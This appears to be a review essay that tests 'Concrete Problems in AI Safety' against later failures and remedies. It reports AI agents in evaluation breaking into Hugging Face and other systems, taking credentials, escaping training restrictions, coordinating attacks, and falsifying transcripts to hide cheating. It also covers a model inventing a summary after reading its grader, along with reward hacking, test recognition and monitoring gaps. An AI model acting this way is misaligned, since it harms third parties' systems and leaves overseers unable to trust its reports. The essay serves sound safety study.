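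The incident harmed several organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for its messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Others got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

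OpenAI called reward hacking a primary driver of the incident and illustrated its account with the 2016 boat race. The comparison is partly fair, since the boat and the agents both pursued a score in a way that defeated its purpose, and kept doing so to the detriment of everything else around them. But the boat learned to circle because circling earned points, while the ExploitGym agents acted on a false theory about how somebody would judge them. OpenAI did find that more complex kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its main model, and that the training had rewarded them. It concluded that this may have contributed to the behaviour in July. If so, training rewards helped produce the behaviour in both cases, but an investigation after the event can't show this as an experiment could.

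The break-in fits the paper's idea of a side effect less well. Unlike the robot that knocks over a vase, the agents entered other companies' systems on purpose, because they expected to find something useful there. An outage on 4 July is a closer match. Earlier agent activity had overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services until it stopped working, which no agent intended. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested penalising an agent for putting itself in a position to do damage, as when a robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An agent that collects other people's credentials is in such a position, whatever it intends to do with them.

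Safe exploration covers part of what happened before July. In May and June, agents in OpenAI's training runs found ways to reach the internet and one another, against the company's restrictions. This is close to what Amodei and colleagues feared, because the agents tried forbidden things while they were learning, with real networks within reach. The July agents were being tested, so they were no longer learning in that sense. They also did not fail through ignorance, as a robot does when it puts a wet mop into a socket. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and continued, while some other agents recognised what was happening and refused to take part. The paper had suggested that an agent that knows more can avoid dangerous experiments, but that helps only if the agent also treats the danger as a reason to stop.

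OpenAI named three further causes that have no heading of their own in the 2016 paper. The agents persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and took on goals from one another. Its figures on persistence are striking. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up:

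$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The shared goals are less like the problems in the paper, which mostly describes a single agent and its designer. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent told it to go ahead.

Neither report gives a rate that applies to other systems. METR wrote that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them, but many of the rest may never have found the messages. Nearly 60% of the agents that took part in the exchange joined the attack. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Companies choose what to report, so the number of known incidents is weak evidence of whether they are becoming more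 frequent.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A later medical case closely matches the 2016 paper's account of distributional shift as a silent failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which tests three of the original five problems against real failures, describes a cancer-treatment adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed with IBM's Watson. The centre spent 62 million dollars on it over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patients' records, so the system learned from official guidelines and medical journals instead.

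In 2018 regulators approved a drug that worked very well on tumours with a particular genetic mutation, based on evidence from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. In the notation used earlier, the correct answer $y$ for the same patient $x$ had changed, so $p_0(y|x)$ no longer equalled $p^*(y|x)$ and importance weighting could not have helped. The project closed before any doctor was confident enough to use the system on patients.

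Raji and Dobbe themselves discuss the case under scalable oversight, because the designers had to train the system on a substitute for what doctors do. A single case can fit both headings, so it is hard to count how often each problem occurred.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how language models behave outside their training conditions. The four pairs of models had trained by RL largely on mathematics and programming, yet gaming also rose by 43% in settings that involved neither. Testing only for cheating in code would have missed this. Unlike a speech recogniser confused by noise, the models competently applied a habit from training in these unfamiliar settings.

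In another of the eight settings, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing because its file is empty, and a grading program checks only that every answer has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the file was empty, read the grading program, and then made up a summary. The 2016 paper called for systems that recognise when they lack the information to answer. This model recognised that but gave the user no sign of it, so a better sense of its own uncertainty would not have been enough.

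### Too much to check

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced the problem of scalable oversight themselves. Three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to read, each extremely long. If all three had done nothing but read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each transcript. There were also more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimated that it spent about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI had provided, and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

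This is the shortage of supervision that Amodei and colleagues described, but their account assumes that the record of the work is accurate. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. METR found such falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. MIRI's 2016 agenda had considered the possibility of this kind of deception in its discussion of informed oversight.

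A more ordinary version of the problem arises whenever somebody grades work by its result. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examined how language models reason on difficult science questions, notes that checking the final answer cannot distinguish a model that derived it from one that searched for something that fits. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing, a model that says it cannot solve the question gets 0, while one that guesses with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so the reward always favours guessing. The paper offers this as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts. It did not test the conjecture by training models with and without such a reward.

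A team that lacks the resources to inspect how a model reached its answers will reward the ones that look right, like a supervisor who checks only for visible dirt. The model will then learn whatever produces those answers.

### What real accidents add

Raji and Dobbe mainly criticise the paper's technical categories for leaving out much of what goes wrong when people use AI. Two of their examples are fatal crashes, which they discuss under safe exploration because car companies were collecting data for their systems on public roads. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists mostly asked why the software had not recognised the lorry or the woman crossing the road.

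Federal investigators asked why nobody had stopped the cars. The Uber's safety operator had been looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior afterwards but rarely did, and the investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla's driver could have taken over at any time but relied too heavily on the system. The car monitored his attention by how he handled the steering wheel, and this method did not work well. In both cars, the safety mechanism worked as designed, but people did not use it as its designers had assumed they would.

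Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect fits the definition in *Concrete Problems* even less well. Netflix had released customers' viewing data for a public competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over the exposure of private records. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed down without the legal threat, since it gained from more accurate recommendations. They argue that whoever controls a system chooses whose interests count, and sometimes does so knowing the harm to others. They also include harms from building AI, such as poorly paid work labelling disturbing images, which arise before any agent acts. *Concrete Problems* treats privacy as a separate subject and limits accidents to unintended harm, so most of this lies outside its stated scope. Raji and Dobbe object that a field that adopts those limits as its definition of safety will overlook the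 harms beyond them. Dobbe (2025) renewed the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

Raji and Dobbe picked a handful of examples to match the paper's definitions, so their case studies cannot show what share of accidents has organisational causes. The technical faults were also necessary in both crashes. A car that had recognised the pedestrian, for example, would not have needed an attentive operator. Their evidence shows that a recurring technical failure may explain only part of why somebody was hurt, but it does not refute the claim that the same problems appeared in later systems.

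The Hugging Face incident supports the paper on this point, although the systems involved were far more capable than any the paper studied. OpenAI had a monitoring tool that could read its models' reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour. It used the tool on many of its training runs but had not switched it on for the tests in which the attack took place. Of the paper's three kinds of accident, this omission comes closest to the one in which the designer checks too rarely. However, the paper attributes that kind to checking being too expensive, and OpenAI already had the tool.

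## Did the proposed remedies carry over, and did early failures give warning?

The failures that Amodei and colleagues described kept appearing, but the remedies they proposed fared very differently. Learning a reward from a small amount of human judgement became a standard way of training language models. The general penalty on side effects has hardly been used outside small simulated worlds.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

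"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested training agents that rarely see their true reward. A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which shared two authors with the earlier paper, Christiano and Amodei, tested a closely related idea on simulated robots and Atari games. The agent never saw the true reward. Instead, a person compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, while the agent learned by RL to score well according to this model.

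The reward model gives each clip a total score. If two clips score $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, which produces a numerical reward that nobody had to write down.

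The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, each taking a person three to five seconds, agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons learned a good deal in most games but often did worse than ordinary RL. In one game they never passed the first level, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. The most persuasive result was a simulated robot that learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

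The same experiments also produced reward hacking. In one test, a program that knew the game's real score replaced the human judge and made all its comparisons at the start of training. Because the reward model had captured only part of the goal, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so their rallies went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

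Researchers later replaced the clips with text. A person compares two answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict the choice, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model. By 2022 several groups had used this method to teach language models to summarize, answer questions and act as general assistants. This is the best evidence for the transferable-work claim, because a technique developed on simulated robots and Atari games worked on much more capable systems of a kind the 2016 paper hardly considered. The technique probably spread so widely because it also made the models more useful.

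### How far a learned reward can be trusted

Schulman, another of the six authors, helped to measure the method's limits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can be trained against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead, defined its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As a language model optimized a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

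In the simplest version, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the best. Let $d$ measure how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would usually write (formally, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The true score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. As an illustration, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It is back to zero when $d$ is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

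Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. In this setting, unlike in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the more capable system did not exploit its reward more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warned that their laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

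Later work found the same problem elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and quality still rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement grew roughly as

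$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the square of the distance $d$. Once the comparisons are the limiting factor, further training adds nothing and may do harm. More comparisons help very slowly. To double the improvement, $\log M$ has to be four times as large, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The theory behind the formula assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to decide what to compare next. It therefore doesn't rule out faster gains from continuing feedback of the kind that fixed the Pong agents.

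Both experiments treat the judge as correct by definition. If people prefer answers that only look right, the reward model will learn that preference, and will learn it more accurately with more comparisons. Learning from comparisons does not remove this difficulty, which Christiano had described with his party planner example.

### Penalties that worked in toy worlds

Amodei and colleagues had also asked for simple environments in which to study side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* supplied some, set on small grids like chessboards, and described them as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that fails on a grid is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder, but passing is much weaker evidence that it would be safe there.

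Researchers used such grids to develop two versions of the general penalty on change. Relative reachability, by Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. A broken vase, for example, rules out every future in which the vase is whole. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced situations with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them:

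$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $Q_i$ is the best score the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each with a score of 5 if the robot does nothing, and breaking the vase reduces two of those scores to zero. The scores then change by 10 out of a total of 20. If λ is 0.67, the robot loses about 0.33, so it will take the detour if the shortcut gains it only 0.1, even though nobody has told it what the vase is worth.

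Turner and colleagues tested their penalty, attainable utility preservation, on five grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. Their agent passed all five tests, and relative reachability passed three. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalizes only lost options, and an agent that avoids being shut down loses none. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. The difference came from design choices like this one, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its grid, and a version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test.

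The penalties were harder to apply in bigger worlds. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game with complex, changing patterns that an agent can easily disturb, and concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, dynamic worlds. Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to the game with a single auxiliary goal. On one task, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On another, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects. On a third, the agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent and still caused 63% as many side effects. The agents were tested in the same worlds they had trained in. When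 the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

Researchers extended the penalties from grids to a harder game with mixed success, but the penalties have had little influence on current models. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concluded that they work only in relatively simple environments, largely because they require an agent to observe its surroundings fully. Researchers have started to adapt them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a descendant of attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and kept the rate of harmful choices near a chosen target, though the agents completed fewer tasks. They regard the method as poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average.

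*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) used a simpler penalty on language-model agents that did one another favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. The penalty cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours the agents did from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers had specified the harm to penalize, whereas the 2016 paper proposed a general penalty so that designers would not have to specify harms.

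The test environments have lasted better than the penalties. In 2026, researchers ran language models through the 2017 grids, which were built for a different kind of agent. *HarvestBench* (2026) belongs to the same tradition and measures whether a language-model agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

### Overseers weaker than the system

In its discussion of scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumed that a person with enough time could judge the work. Later research has concentrated on the harder case of an overseer less capable than the system. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The method depends on people being better at judging an argument than at finding the answer themselves. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's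 judgements, and researchers check whether it outperforms the weaker model.

How well a strong student learns from the weak teacher depends on the pattern of the teacher's errors as well as their number. If the teacher gets 30% of its judgements wrong at random, the student may find the rule behind the other 70% and outperform it. But if the errors all concern one kind of case, such as plans that look good but will fail, the student can learn them as part of the rule.

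According to Overman and Bayati, experiments have identified conditions in which weak language models can judge stronger ones and conditions in which they can't. In 2025, theorists analysed when debate remains reliable if one side uses obfuscated arguments, whose flaws a judge cannot easily find. Another 2025 study examined how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in capability between overseer and system. This work fills a gap in the 2016 agenda, which proposed no experiment that gave the same task to a weaker and a stronger system. But researchers can score these experiments only where they already know the right answers, and they would no longer know them for a system that had surpassed everyone.

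### Models that recognise a test

Test results are informative only if a system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run.

To see what this does to a measurement, suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $b$ in ordinary use, recognises a share $a$ of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will measure

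$$b_{measured} = b\,(1 - a)$$

Suppose a remedy appears to reduce misbehaviour from 10% to 4% while evaluation awareness rises from 2% to 20.6%. After correction for awareness, the true rates are 10.2% and 5.0%, so the remedy halved misbehaviour, a modest difference from the measured 60% reduction. But if the model recognised 90% of its tests, a measured rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 40%.

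These corrections assume that the tests a model recognises are otherwise like the rest, which is probably too optimistic. Dangerous situations are hard to stage convincingly, so a model may recognise those tests most often, which would make the measurements least reliable where they matter most. Researchers can detect some of this recognition by reading the model's written reasoning, but that record may be incomplete.

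A treacherous turn would require a model to recognise tests and to have a reason to exploit that ability. The OpenAI figure is evidence only of recognition. A model may behave better in a test just because its training taught it what graded tasks look like. Whatever the reason, the early-warning claim is harder to rely on, because a failure can disappear from tests but still occur in use. It is also harder to tell whether a remedy has carried over, since training may have improved the model's behaviour or only its ability to spot tests.

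### Failures reduced while they were measurable

Some failures have nevertheless shown up early enough for researchers to measure and reduce them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a collaboration involving Anthropic, gave this work to AI agents. It covered ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small language model in runs of about 30 minutes, and using the scores to improve their next attempt.

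The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, so agents could not succeed by improving on just some of them. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in open-ended conversations for almost every failure. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

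The agents also outperformed people, but the comparison favored the agents. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 useless methods were scored with random errors of about 2 points, the best would still appear to gain about 5 points.

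This is good evidence for both claims within a limited range. Researchers could measure the failures in small models, and the remedies carried over to somewhat larger ones. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks and left out harder problems such as scalable oversight. Their monitors also detected agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, or by building training data to imitate a benchmark.

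*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why success on measurable failures may not extend to failures that are harder to measure. Much of alignment research is hard to supervise, and automated researchers doing this work could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a system safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

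A visible early failure does not guarantee a timely response. OpenAI's agents had got around their restrictions weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This was a milder form of the same failure, as the early-warning claim predicts, but the company still had not switched on its monitoring tool for the July tests.
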